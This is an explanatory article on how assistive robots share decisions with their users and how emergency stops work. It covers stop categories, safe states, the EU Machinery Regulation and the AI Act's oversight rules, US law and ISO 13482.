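# Human Control and Emergency Stops in Assistive Robots

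## Who decides, and what a stop does

An assistive robot helps a person with daily living. It may spoon up food, lift a cup, fetch the laundry or support weak legs. Makers sell some assistive robots as medical devices and others as consumer products. The user, meaning the person the robot helps, is often disabled or old. Many users also have a carer, a family member or paid worker who is physically present. Some robots add a remote operator, who steers or supervises the machine over a network from elsewhere. Because the robot works within reach of the user and sometimes carries their weight, its designers have to settle who makes each decision during a task and what happens to the user when the robot stops.

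### Six decisions in a drink of water

*Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026), a study with people paralysed in all four limbs, includes a task in which a wheeled robot brings the user a cup with a straw. The user controls the robot with muscle signals and has to drive it to the cup, grasp the cup and bring it to the face. The robot is lower than the face of a person in a wheelchair, so its wrist must also tilt and roll until the end of the straw is near the mouth. The task ends when the user drinks.

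That errand involves at least six decisions, and the user and the robot can handle each one in three ways. The user can command the step, the robot can propose it and wait for confirmation (the user's explicit approval of that one action), or the robot can go ahead while the user can still interrupt.

| Decision | The user commands | The robot proposes, the user confirms | The robot acts, the user can interrupt |
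|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to act | The user starts the arm when thirsty | The robot asks whether the user wants a drink | The robot brings water every two hours |
| What to fetch | The user steers the gripper to the cup | The robot marks a cup on a screen and waits for a yes | The robot picks the likeliest cup |
| Which path | The user pushes a joystick left, forward, up | The robot shows a planned path and waits | The robot plans the path and sets off |
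| How fast | The user presses "slower" or "faster" | The robot suggests a slower approach to the face | The robot picks a speed below a fixed limit |
| When to touch the person | The user brings the straw to the lips | The robot halts short of the mouth until the user agrees | The robot moves the straw to the lips unless the user calls it off |
| When to give up | The user stops trying | The robot asks after a failed grasp whether to try again | The robot retries or puts the cup down by its own rule |

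Few real devices fit in one column. The user of the Jaco, an arm that the Canadian company Kinova makes for powered wheelchairs, commands the hand with a joystick, but software works out what each joint must do and keeps the hand at a constant angle to the seat so the water doesn't tip out on the way. According to Kinova's *Jaco Assistive robot user guide*, an installer also sets speed limits and no-go zones around the user's body before the first use, and the arm never exceeds 20 centimetres per second. The installer therefore decides part of "which path" and "how fast". The arm sometimes departs from a joystick command to avoid a collision, which is a small veto, meaning that the robot refuses or cancels a command on safety grounds.

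In shared control, the user's command and the robot's own plan together determine the motion. The user and the robot can handle separate parts of the job. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who positions the hand while the robot controls its orientation or grip force. The robot can also combine the user's command with its own in a weighted sum.

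The label "fully autonomous" describes how a robot carries out a task, including how it moves and grasps objects, but not who chose the task. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* describes three settings for robots that people control with their gaze and brain signals. In the lowest, the user navigates, selects objects and orders each action. In the middle one, the user picks a landmark and the robot drives there alone. In the highest, "full automation", the user conveys only an intention, such as a particular drink, but still decides whether the robot acts and what it fetches. The review *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics* likewise counts a robot as fully autonomous if it carries out every action by itself, even when a person has sent it for food.

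### What happens if the user does nothing

A human is in the loop when the robot cannot take a given step until a person commands or confirms it. Under supervision with a right to interrupt, the robot takes the step without waiting, while a person watches and can stop it. In practice, the two differ in what the robot does when the person gives no input. If the user dozes off, coughs or loses the signal from a head switch while the robot is bringing a cup, the robot waits with the cup in the air if it needs confirmation for the next step, but keeps moving toward the user if it is only supervised.

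Definitions used elsewhere are looser. An EU expert group, whose text appears in *Human Agency and Oversight*, defines the human in the loop as the capability to intervene in every decision cycle, and adds that this is often "neither possible nor desirable". That is clearly true of a robot arm's low-level control, which corrects the motors many times a second. It is much less obvious for contact with the user's mouth, which happens once per sip.

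Supervision is also demanding. *Human control of AI systems* lists the supervisor's classical duties as planning the task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring, intervening, and learning for next time. Monitoring and intervening take time that the user may not have. At the Jaco's top speed, a cup 30 centimetres from the user's face reaches it in a second and a half. In that time the user must notice that something is wrong and send a signal through whatever switch, sensor or voice channel still works.

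Confirmation also takes time, because the user has to answer more questions and wait longer for a drink. Some people still want it. On the ten-level scale of automation introduced by the engineers Sheridan and Verplank, a level 5 machine suggests actions but carries them out only with consent. In the interviews for *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots* (2026), care workers expected the least autonomy on average, and some wanted even less than level 5. "I give orders, he has to respond," one of them said. However, they were talking about robots they would work beside, and the people being assisted may want a different level of autonomy.

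### Independence and control can pull apart

Drinking without a carer and deciding how and when to drink are both valuable, and a person can have one without the other. A robot that brings water every two hours and puts the straw to the user's lips removes the need for a carer but takes away much of the user's control over how and when they drink. A user who tells a human assistant "the blue cup, slowly, now stop" has that control but still needs another person's help.

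Disability rights law emphasizes control. *General comment No. 5* (2017), from the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, defines independent living as the freedom to choose and control, not solely as the ability to carry out daily activities by oneself. It also holds that people who need personal assistance may choose how much control to exercise over the service, so a user who chooses to leave the path and speed to a robot gives up no independence.

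Experiments have measured the narrower sense of agency, which is the feeling of being in control of one's actions and their results. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), 24 participants grasped objects with an assistive arm that gave varying amounts of help, and they felt less in control when it helped more. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) separated two factors that usually occur together, whether the robot moves by itself and whether an outsider programs or steers it. In that study, 21 people rated descriptions of four versions of a household robot on a five-point scale. The statistical model put a robot that the user had taught to move by itself about 0.9 points below one that the user steers, and a robot steered by a remote operator about 2.0 points below. The two effects overlap, so a robot that moves by itself on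 the manufacturer's program was about 1.9 points below, practically level with the remotely steered one.

The participants were between 18 and 34, nearly all had some college education, and they rated robots they had seen in a video. Their ratings are therefore weak evidence of how someone who has needed help with every drink for ten years would feel. Still, the result suggests that users may object less to a robot moving by itself than to one following somebody else's instructions. The participants wanted more control for themselves as the risk of a task rose, for example when the robot was to prepare a snack for a child with allergies.

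### Letting go, and pressing the red button

An ordinary stop, the most common kind, happens when the user centres the joystick or the task ends. The arm halts and holds its pose under power, ready for the next command. The robot's own safety system triggers a protective stop, for example when a sensor detects a person too close. The manual page *Protective stop and emergency stop* describes how safety inputs on one ABB industrial controller connect to the outputs of presence-sensing devices. A person triggers an emergency stop with a single action to avert danger, and it holds until somebody deliberately resets it.

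A hold-to-run control moves the robot only while the user holds it, so letting go serves as an ordinary stop for every movement. To return the Jaco arm to its preset "Home" position, for example, the user holds down a button until the arm arrives. Another Kinova arm has a similar "hold to play" button, which runs a stored sequence of movements only while someone presses it. With these controls, the arm stops without a deliberate command if the user faints or drops the control. However, holding a control takes steady effort, which some users may find hard to sustain, and a spasm that clamps the hand shut keeps the arm moving. Letting go also does not replace an emergency stop, because the next touch of the control sets the arm moving again.

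*Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) sets the rules for the red emergency stop button, and European law separately makes such a stop compulsory on most machines. The standard requires that a single human action trigger the stop, that it work at all times, and that it override every other function in every operating mode without impairing other protections, such as the release of a trapped person. The stop must hold, and no start command may take effect, until someone intentionally resets it. The reset must not itself start the machine, so someone has to give a new start command. IDEC's *ISO13850*, a switch maker's guide to the standard, also quotes a clause requiring the operating instructions to tell people to inspect the machine for the cause before they release the button.

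ISO 13849-1 grades the reliability of a safety function in five performance levels, from a to e, by the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. ISO 13850 requires at least level c for an emergency stop, which means fewer than three dangerous failures per million hours of operation.

The stop must also not create additional hazards, and nobody should have to think through its effects before pressing it. Both clauses matter for a robot that touches people. ISO treats the emergency stop as a complement to other safeguards, never a substitute, and exempts machines on which a stop would not reduce the risk.

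An emergency stop needs somebody who can press it. ISO defines the stop device as manually actuated, and the clauses that IDEC quotes recommend a height of 0.6 to 1.7 metres and require direct access for the operator and for others who might need it. That suits a factory worker, or a carer standing next to the wheelchair. But the person drinking through the straw may be unable to lift a hand, and the carer may be out of the house, as the buyer hoped the robot would allow. The standard permits other devices. D'Ascoli, Lord-Fonda and colleagues, in *Collaborative Cyborg Backpack Platform (CoBorg) Standards Presentation*, list pull cords, bars, handles and foot pedals as well as push buttons, and these students replaced the awkward button on their own wearable robot with the red pull cord from a treadmill. A cord helps a wearer with working arms, but not a user who steers by gaze.

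### What each stop does to the cup

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the power. *Stop Categories*, by the robot-arm maker Universal Robots, summarises them. Category 0 removes power at once. Category 1 brings the robot to a controlled halt and then removes power. Category 2 also brings it to a controlled halt but leaves the power on.

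In a category 0 stop, whether the water spills depends on the arm's brakes. Kinova warns that the Jaco falls when someone turns the power off, and tells people to support its wrist first. The user in the wheelchair cannot do that, so the cup comes down with the arm, quite possibly into the user's lap. An arm with brakes on every joint stays up but may jerk. *Glossaries*, from another robot arm's manual, describes how each joint brakes as fast as it can and the arm may leave its programmed path. The *User Manual* of a small arm with brakes on only three joints describes how the wrist goes free when the power is cut, and the tool may sink slowly under its own weight. The free wrist lowers the risk of pinning or pinching somebody, but it can no longer keep a cup level.

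A category 1 stop avoids the jerk. The arm slows along its planned path and loses power once it stands still or, on the ABB controller, after about one second. If the arm took that whole second to slow evenly from 20 centimetres per second, it would travel another 10 centimetres, which is a long way if the straw is already at the lips. On the small arm, a category 1 emergency stop also leaves the wrist free to move under gravity once the power is off.

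A category 2 stop is best for someone drinking, because the arm holds the cup in place and nothing spills. But it keeps the motors powered, and a faulty motor or controller may be the reason the arm stopped. Designers therefore must not use it to respond to danger, as wenglor's *Stop Category* explains. D'Ascoli and colleagues list only categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops under ISO 13850, so the red button must not trigger a category 2 stop.

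A designer can avoid much of this problem with hardware. ISO notes that auxiliary equipment such as braking devices or magnetic chucks, which grip a workpiece, may have to keep working through an emergency stop. The equivalents on a drinking arm are brakes that close when the power fails and a gripper that stays shut without power. If these are missing, a carer who sees the arm moving wrongly with hot tea above the user's legs has to weigh the risk of a scald against the risk of a collision before pressing the stop, a decision ISO wanted to spare people.

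### The safe state

The safe state is the condition that a machine must reach after a stop or a fault so that it endangers nobody. A circular saw is in a safe state when it stands still without power. For the drinking arm, the safe state depends on what the arm is doing. If it loses power above the table, it only spills the drink. If the straw is between the user's teeth, a locked arm may press on the mouth and a limp one may drop the cup, so it may be safer for the arm to back away a few centimetres before stopping. ISO allows an emergency stop to include reversing the motion, but ISO 13850 has no rules for how to do this.

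Backing away also carries risks. The Jaco's Home function retracts the arm at the touch of a button, but Kinova forbids using it with liquids because the wrist may turn on the way and spill them. The arm's parked position comes closest to a safe state. The gripper, and if possible the elbow, rests on a fixed part of the wheelchair, so the motors have very little to hold up and a power cut changes almost nothing. However, the arm needs power and time to reach this position, and the gripper must be empty.

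A table or a wheelchair frame can support the weight of an arm. A powered leg brace that holds up its wearer has no such support within reach in the middle of a step. A dynamically stable robot doesn't either. It stays upright only while its motors are actively balancing it, so it falls over if it loses power.

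## The European rule that machines must have an emergency stop

Section 1.2.4.3 of Annex III to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, makes emergency stops compulsory. The same clause applies to a saw, a robotic arm that helps someone drink and a robot that walks. Annex III lists the essential health and safety requirements that a machine must meet before anyone may sell it or put it into service in the Union. The manufacturer is responsible for meeting them, so a family that buys a robot doesn't have to work out where a stop button should go.

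The regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Some notices still give 14 January, which legislators first printed and later corrected. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, lists both dates. Until the regulation applies, the Machinery Directive of 2006 remains in force, with an almost identical clause on emergency stops. According to the law firm Gowling WLG's briefing *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), there is no transition period, although dealers may keep selling units that the maker placed on the market before the changeover. The consolidated text of 29 May 2026 includes one amendment, about goods that are scarce in a crisis. A further amendment in July 2026 concerns artificial intelligence. Neither changes the emergency-stop clause.

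### The duty and its exceptions

The maker must fit machinery with one or more devices that let a person avert existing or imminent danger. The rule defines machinery as an assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves, driven by something other than human or animal effort. This definition covers robot arms, powered leg braces and humanoids.

Portable machines that a person holds or guides by hand, such as a motorised spoon that steadies a trembling hand, are exempt. The Machinery Regulation instead requires that they present no risk of continuing to run after the person lets go of the handles, so letting go replaces pressing an emergency stop button.

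The other exemption is for machines on which an emergency stop would not lessen the risk, for one of only two permitted reasons. One is that it would not shorten the stopping time. A hold-to-run arm that halts on release as fast as its brakes allow might qualify. But if a spasm can clamp the user's hand around the control, a carer with a separate button could stop the arm sooner, so the maker's case for leaving out the button is weak.

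The other reason is that the device would not enable "the special measures required to deal with the risk". The text has no example, but a natural one is a hoist that has stuck with a person in the air. The person needs to be lowered, and stopping the hoist would not do that.

Neither reason for the exception covers a stop that would itself injure somebody, so the exception is hard to apply to robots that fall when the power is cut. Their makers have two other provisions to work with. Under Annex III, if the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the design must come as close to it as possible. The emergency stop clause also has its own rule about stops that cause harm.

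### What the stop has to do

The device must stop the hazardous process as quickly as possible, "without creating additional risks". These demands conflict when the fastest stop is a power cut and the arm is holding hot tea. The sensible reading is that the maker should choose the fastest stop that adds no new danger. The rule requires the hazardous process to stop, not necessarily every motor, so a robot could halt its arm while keeping its gripper closed or its legs balancing.

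Where necessary, the Machinery Regulation also requires the device to trigger certain safeguard movements or allow somebody to trigger them, whereas ISO 13850 merely permits such movements. If a drinking arm is safe only after it has backed away from the user's teeth, its emergency stop ought to make it back away. The regulation leaves the direction, speed and distance to the maker's risk assessment, which can draw on more specific standards such as ISO 13482 for service robots.

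The rules on holding and resetting the stop, and on keeping it available in every operating mode, match those of ISO 13850. Two neighbouring clauses make these rules more useful for assistive robots. A selected mode overrides all other modes except the emergency stop. If a robot has several control positions, using one must lock out the others, except for the stop controls, so a remote operator who takes over the steering can't disable a stop switch on the user's headrest.

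The regulation requires the emergency stop to be clearly visible and quickly accessible, but it doesn't require the switch to be on the headrest or describe the person who has to reach it. A separate clause on ergonomics requires the interface to suit the foreseeable characteristics of the operators, including their strength. Operators are people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine. A man who steers a feeding arm with his eyes is plainly an operator, so a button he can't press would be hard to justify. If a carer starts the arm and he only eats from it, he is an "exposed person", and the ergonomics clause does not protect him in the same way.

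Under the separate rules for ordinary stops, a machine must cut the energy to the motors concerned once it has stopped. If there is an operational reason to keep the power on, as when an arm holds a cup still between two joystick commands, the machine must monitor the standstill and maintain it. A power failure must not create a hazard, in particular by letting a moving part or a held object fall. The maker of an arm that sinks without power, as the Jaco does, would have to fit brakes or show why the fall endangers nobody. The same applies to drift after a stop, such as the slow sag of an arm whose wrist has no brake.

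### Thirty centimetres before the arm begins to brake

Like ISO 13850, the regulation treats the emergency stop only as a backup to other safeguards. A short calculation shows why. Suppose an arm approaches the face at 0.25 metres per second, the customary ceiling for an industrial robot while somebody stands beside it to program it. The person watching needs 1.0 second to notice the danger and press the button, and the electronics need another 0.2 seconds to respond. Before it begins to brake, the arm travels

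distance = speed × (reaction time + system delay) = 0.25 × (1.0 + 0.2) = 0.30 metres.

Braking adds a distance equal to the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. At a gentle deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, this is 3 centimetres.

Reaction time matters most, and one second is not a pessimistic estimate. Marc Green's review of driver braking, *How Long Does It Take to Stop?* (2000), put it at roughly 0.7 seconds for drivers who expect to brake and 1.5 seconds for drivers taken by surprise. Drivers keep a foot near the pedal, whereas someone who must turn their head to find a switch could easily need three seconds, though that figure is an assumption. The table keeps the system delay at 0.2 seconds and adds a column for the Jaco's top speed.

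| What triggers the stop | Reaction time | Travel before braking at 0.25 m/s | Travel before braking at 0.20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sensor, with no person involved | 0 s | 5 cm | 4 cm |
| A person who expects to press | 0.7 s | 22.5 cm | 18 cm |
| The person in the example | 1.0 s | 30 cm | 24 cm |
| A person taken by surprise | 1.5 s | 42.5 cm | 34 cm |
| A user with a slow switch | 3.0 s | 80 cm | 64 cm |

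A spoon moving toward the mouth is well within those distances for about the last second. To keep its travel below 5 centimetres with a one-second reaction time, the arm would have to move at about 4 centimetres per second, and the last 30 centimetres of every mouthful would take seven seconds. Some users may accept that, but others will find that their food gets cold before they finish.

Protection against the first contact therefore has to come from features that don't depend on anyone reacting, such as low force, soft parts and a protective stop. The Machinery Regulation requires makers to remove hazards by design where possible, then add protective measures, and only then warn people about the remaining risks. It also directs them to avoid work that demands long, concentrated monitoring, and guarding a feeding robot with a finger on the button is work of that kind. The button is still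 worth having because it can end a contact that would otherwise continue, such as an arm pressing on somebody's neck, even if the stop comes 1.2 seconds late.

### Robots that learn, and robots that explain themselves

The preamble to the European Union's original text describes newer machines that do defined tasks in structured surroundings but can learn new actions there. It says later machines are expected to work in unstructured places, such as construction sites. Most homes are also unstructured.

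Annex III sets several requirements for machines with what it calls fully or partially self-evolving behaviour. Their control systems must not let them act beyond their defined task and movement space. This is easy to apply to a feeding arm, whose task is a meal and whose space lies between the plate and the mouth. It is much harder to apply to a household robot whose maker defines the task as "help around the house", and the clause does not limit how broad the definition may be. Learning must also not change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard. For example, a user could teach an arm to bring the spoon from the left, but must not be able to teach it to exceed its safe speed near the face.

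It must also be possible at all times to correct the machine to maintain its inherent safety. The clause does not specify who makes the correction or set a time limit, so an update from the maker's office might satisfy it as well as a command from the user. The machine's software-based safety systems must record the data behind their safety-related decisions, and the maker must keep the records for a year. These records serve only to prove conformity when a national authority asks for them, so an injured user has no right to them under this clause.

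Section 1.1.6 adds that, where relevant, such a machine should respond to people appropriately and tell operators its planned actions, including "what it is going to do and why". An arm might announce that it is moving to the cup because the user looked at the cup. That gives the user a chance to object, which is somewhat useful at the distances in the table, but the robot doesn't have to wait for an answer.

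Under the Machinery Regulation, if one control can trigger several different actions, the machine must clearly display the chosen action and, where necessary, require confirmation. Many disabled people operate everything through a single switch that steps through a menu, so this old rule about control panels could matter more to them than the new ones about learning. Otherwise, the regulation mostly lets the maker choose between command, confirmation and supervision. A robot in automatic mode may start by itself if this doesn't create a hazard, so the robot that brings water every two hours could be legal.

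### Lost connections and distant supervisors

Under the regulation, a failure of a wireless link must not lead to a hazardous situation. A machine that somebody drives by remote control must stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control, if a stop signal arrives, if the machine detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if no validation signal arrives within a set time. Stopping immediately is sensible for a robot on wheels, but the maker of a robot that bears a person's weight still has to show that halting in mid-movement is safe.

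Section 3.2.4 covers remote supervision of autonomous mobile machinery, which the Machinery Regulation defines as mobile machinery that ensures its own essential safety functions without permanent interaction with an operator. The definition doesn't depend on where the machine is used, so the section can apply to a robot that drives itself between the kitchen and the bedroom, provided the robot falls under the regulation.

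Under that section, the supervisor may only stop the robot, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The robot must accept these orders only while the supervisor can see its movements and working area, directly or through cameras, and while the protective devices work. It must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active. A strict reading would require someone to have a view of the bedroom whenever the robot might need an order there, a problem that doesn't arise in factories. But the section applies only "where relevant", and the supervision need not be permanent. The user could also act as supervisor, using a tablet in bed. How market authorities will apply the section to private homes is unclear.

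A remote operator who steers the gripper to a medicine bottle does much more than give those three orders. Under the regulation, a person who guides a mobile machine from a distance is a driver, and the rules on lost connections apply to that machine.

Under the chapter on mobile machines, section 1.2.4, which includes the emergency stop, does not apply to "the travelling function". Instead, the driver must have a main device for slowing and stopping and, where safety requires it, an independent emergency device in case the main one fails. The emergency stop clause therefore covers a wheeled robot's arm but not its driving. If walking counts as travelling, the clause doesn't cover a humanoid's legs either, and the hardest cases come under a more general duty to slow down, stop and stay put safely. The text was evidently written with tractors and diggers in mind, and it doesn't address machines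 that can't stand still without power.

### Household appliances and medical devices

Not every home robot is machinery in the legal sense. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under the directives on low-voltage equipment or radio equipment. A battery-powered robot with Wi-Fi is radio equipment. The Commission's guide to the older directive describes household appliances as equipment for housekeeping such as washing, cleaning and cooking, which clearly covers a robot vacuum cleaner and could also cover a robot that folds laundry. Helping somebody out of a chair is not housekeeping, but one robot may soon do both. If the exclusion applies, the robot must still be safe, but its maker has no specific duty to fit an emergency stop. This would be an odd result for a strong robot with arms, and it could depend on how the maker describes the product.

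Many assistive robots are medical devices instead. Under the Medical Device Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for certain medical purposes, including alleviating or compensating for a disability. The same robotic arm can therefore be a medical device when sold to people with paralysis and plain machinery when sold to hobby cooks.

An assistive robot that is a medical device is still subject to the machinery rule on emergency stops. Under Article 1(12) of the Medical Device Regulation, devices that are also machinery must meet the machinery requirements where a relevant hazard exists, to the extent that those are more specific than the medical ones. Under the medical requirements, makers must protect people from moving parts, reduce the risks from a single fault, and include an alarm if a patient's safety depends on an external power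 supply. Those requirements contain no rule on emergency stops, so the machinery clause is more specific and applies, along with its exceptions.

Article 1(12) of the Medical Device Regulation still cites the Machinery Directive. From 20 January 2027, this counts as a reference to the Machinery Regulation, which does not apply where other Union law covers the same risk more specifically. A manufacturer therefore has to compare the two sets of rules for each hazard. For example, the medical rules may govern the alarm on a powered leg brace while the machinery rules govern its stop device.

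### The call for kill switches in 2017

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robotics, by 396 votes to 123 with 85 abstentions. An annex contains a model "licence for designers", which asks designers to build in obvious opt-out mechanisms ("kill switches") consistent with reasonable design objectives. The press liked the phrase, but the kill-switch provision was never law, because the resolution only asked the Commission to propose legislation and the licence was part of a voluntary code.

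The request was also redundant for most physical robots, because the Machinery Directive had required emergency stops for years, with more precise rules on latching and resetting than anything in the resolution. The annex's code for engineers was more original, since it treats reversibility as a condition of control. A robot should be able to identify which of its actions it can undo, so that the user can get back to an earlier, good state. This works when the robot has opened a door, but not when it has spilled tea on somebody.

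The resolution helped put robots on the legislative agenda. In February 2020 the Commission reported that product safety law, including the Machinery Directive, had gaps in its coverage of new digital technologies. In April 2021 it proposed the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act together. The preamble to the Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, cites the 2020 report as a reason for the new rules.

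### The "stop" button in the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while in use. Oversight measures must fit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice their own tendency to trust it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

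This stop differs from the one in the Machinery Regulation. It interrupts the AI system, which may be only the part that recognises the cup or plans the path, while simpler software goes on controlling the motors. It doesn't have to latch, and it doesn't have to be a button, which helps users who can't press one. It must end in a safe state, a term the machinery clause on emergency stops doesn't use. A robot under both laws could use one control for both purposes, but the maker would have to meet both sets of conditions.

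Article 14 relies on someone, normally the deployer, to assign a person to oversight. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. This covers a care home but not a woman who buys a feeding robot for her own kitchen. If her robot is high-risk, the maker must still design it for oversight, but nobody has to appoint or train a person to carry it out.

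### Which assistive robots are high-risk

To be high-risk under Article 6(1), an AI system must be a safety component of a product covered by listed Union laws, or be such a product itself, and those laws must require an outside body to assess the product. An assistive robot is therefore not automatically high-risk.

The Osborne Clarke text gives the new definition of a safety component from July 2026. It covers components meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and components whose failure endangers them. The preamble to the amending law says that user assistance, automation and convenience are not safety functions. The second part of the definition still seems to cover software for aiming a spoon, even though a maker might argue that it merely assists the user, because the spoon may hit an eye if the software fails. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a legal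 summary, likewise treats AI systems as safety components if their failure could endanger health.

The condition about outside assessment excludes more assistive robots. Powered wheelchairs and patient hoists are normally in class I, the lowest medical class, and their manufacturers assess these devices themselves. A wheelchair-mounted arm in the same class would not be high-risk by this route, however advanced its software. Under the Machinery Regulation, by contrast, an outside body must assess any safety function that relies on machine learning with self-evolving behaviour. Gowling WLG takes this to mean all machine learning in safety functions. The regulation's text is less clear about whether this includes a person detector that was trained in the factory and no longer changes.

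The AI Act also has a separate list of high-risk uses that applies regardless of the product. The list doesn't include assistive robots, but it does include emotion recognition, so a care robot that infers sadness from a user's face may qualify as high-risk. The Act's definition of emotion recognition also mentions inferring "intentions" from biometric data. Read literally, that might include a robotic arm that infers from muscle signals which cup the user wants. However, the examples in the Act's preamble are all states such as anger or amusement, and it's doubtful that the legislators meant to cover such an arm.

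| Example | Is the AI high-risk? | Source of the oversight duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm on a wheelchair, class I medical device | Not by the product route | None in the AI Act | – |
| Exoskeleton for therapy with an AI safety component, class IIa | Yes | Article 14 directly | 2 August 2028 |
| Consumer robot whose self-evolving person detector triggers the protective stop | Yes | Future addition to the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
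| Care robot that infers emotions from the face | Generally yes | Article 14 directly | 2 December 2027 |

### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The dates in the table come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The legislators explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. If at least one unit of a model is lawfully on the market before the date that applies to it, the model may stay on sale without new obligations as long as its design doesn't change significantly.

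For machinery, the Omnibus went further and removed the direct link to Article 14 by moving the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to products in Section B. The Commission must instead add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which also contains the emergency stop requirement. These additions must reflect the Act's rules on human oversight, risk management, record-keeping and incident reports, and must apply by 2 August 2028. Medical devices stayed in Section A, so the same AI component may come under Article 14 in a medical exoskeleton and under a future machinery requirement in a consumer robot.

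Trade unionists and others concerned with workplace safety have objected. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* describes a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and argues that machinery makers have no equivalent AI-specific rules until the Commission acts. In the meantime, makers may use standards written for the AI Act, but those standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

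The complaint is right about data quality and bias, because the Machinery Regulation currently has no comparable rules on them. It is overstated on control, because the clauses on task limits, correction and records apply from January 2027, well before the AI Act's rules would have. If the Commission meets its deadline, machinery will also be covered no later than other regulated products. EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks, observes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the effect depends on what the Commission writes. Nobody yet knows whether the machinery version of Article 14 will require a stop that a paralysed user can operate.

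### No general duty in the United States

No US federal law requires an emergency stop on consumer robots in general. The Consumer Product Safety Commission doesn't approve products before sale, and it must rely on voluntary industry standards where these would adequately reduce the risk and most makers follow them. It has strict mandatory rules about stopping for some products, but none for a robot that carries tea. A walk-behind power mower must stop its blade within three seconds after the operator lets go of the control, and an automatic garage door that meets an obstruction while closing must reverse within two seconds.

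The Food and Drug Administration regulates robots that are medical devices and sets requirements by type of device, as it does for powered exoskeletons. Makers of other robots mostly face legal consequences after something has gone wrong. A company that learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard must report it to the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours and may have to recall the product. In many states, an injured user can also sue, arguing that the design was defective because a reasonable alternative, such as an accessible stop, would have reduced the risk. The possibility of recalls and lawsuits gives American makers a reason to fit an emergency stop, but a European maker has to address whether the robot needs one before selling the first unit.

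## ISO 13482, the safety standard for service robots

The Machinery Regulation leaves many details of speeds and stops to the maker. The most specific guidance for robots that work outside factories and aren't medical devices is ISO 13482, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its first edition is *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014).

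ISO 13482 is voluntary, but a company that falsely claims to comply with it is misrepresenting its product, according to *Robots at your service*, a consumer guide from BSI, Britain's national standards body. After a serious accident, a court could also judge a company against the standard even if the company had never claimed to follow it.

### What the 2014 edition covers

The 2014 edition sets requirements for three types of robot. A mobile servant robot travels and delivers objects or information. A physical assistant robot supports or strengthens a person's movements, as an exoskeleton does for someone who lifts heavy loads. A person carrier robot transports people, usually at low speed and in pedestrian areas. The standard excludes toys, industrial robots, medical devices, and anything faster than 20 kilometres per hour.

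ISO 13482 excludes medical robots, so it does not cover many of the robots that disabled people use. The guidance report ISO/TR 23482-2 (ISO, 2019) classifies robots by purpose rather than design. An exoskeleton that helps a nurse lift a patient is a physical assistant robot, but the same exoskeleton is a medical robot if it compensates for the wearer's disability. By that test, a robot arm that helps people with paralysis drink is also medical. A robot that serves lunch and dispenses a patient's medication belongs to both groups, and its maker should consider both sets of standards.

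The boundary between personal care robots and medical robots is easy to miss. According to BSI's guide, personal care robots can help people get out of bed, but ISO classifies a robot that moves a patient between a bed and a wheelchair as medical.

### Wrong decisions without a fault

A robot can hurt somebody even when all its parts are working. For example, it may mistake a person leaning on a seat for a person sitting in it, and drive off. In the 2014 edition, ISO treats wrong decisions as a separate hazard, with a clause on "incorrect autonomous decisions and actions" alongside those on batteries, noise and sharp shapes.

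According to BSI, the manufacturer must reduce both the chance that the robot makes a wrong decision and the risk that a wrong decision hurts anyone. BSI gives the example of a person carrier, which should make sure that its passenger is sitting correctly before it moves and should stop only where the passenger can get off safely.

A carrier can detect more reliably whether its passenger is seated if it has a second pressure pad in the footrest. A single pad can't tell a seated passenger from someone resting a hand on the cushion, and the second pad rules out many of these mistakes. The maker can also have the robot wait until the passenger presses a button. To make a wrong decision less harmful, the carrier can move forward slowly for the first two seconds, which gives a person who is still standing time to let go.

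ISO assumes that the manufacturer is fully responsible for what the robot does autonomously. A user who operates the robot as intended isn't responsible for harm from its decisions. The manufacturer therefore has to judge which decisions the robot can make on its own without unacceptable risk, and two companies may reach different conclusions about the same task. In 2019, ISO justified this by the low autonomy of the robots then on sale, and expected later editions to expand the clause.

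### A constructed risk assessment

ISO/TR 23482-2 contains worked risk assessments for five robots. The following example about the seated passenger is invented, not taken from that report. It uses the risk graph from ISO 13849-1, whose approach ISO 13482 adopts.

An indoor carrier shaped like an armchair takes an 80-year-old woman around her home. It could start moving while she is still sitting down, causing her to fall and break a hip.

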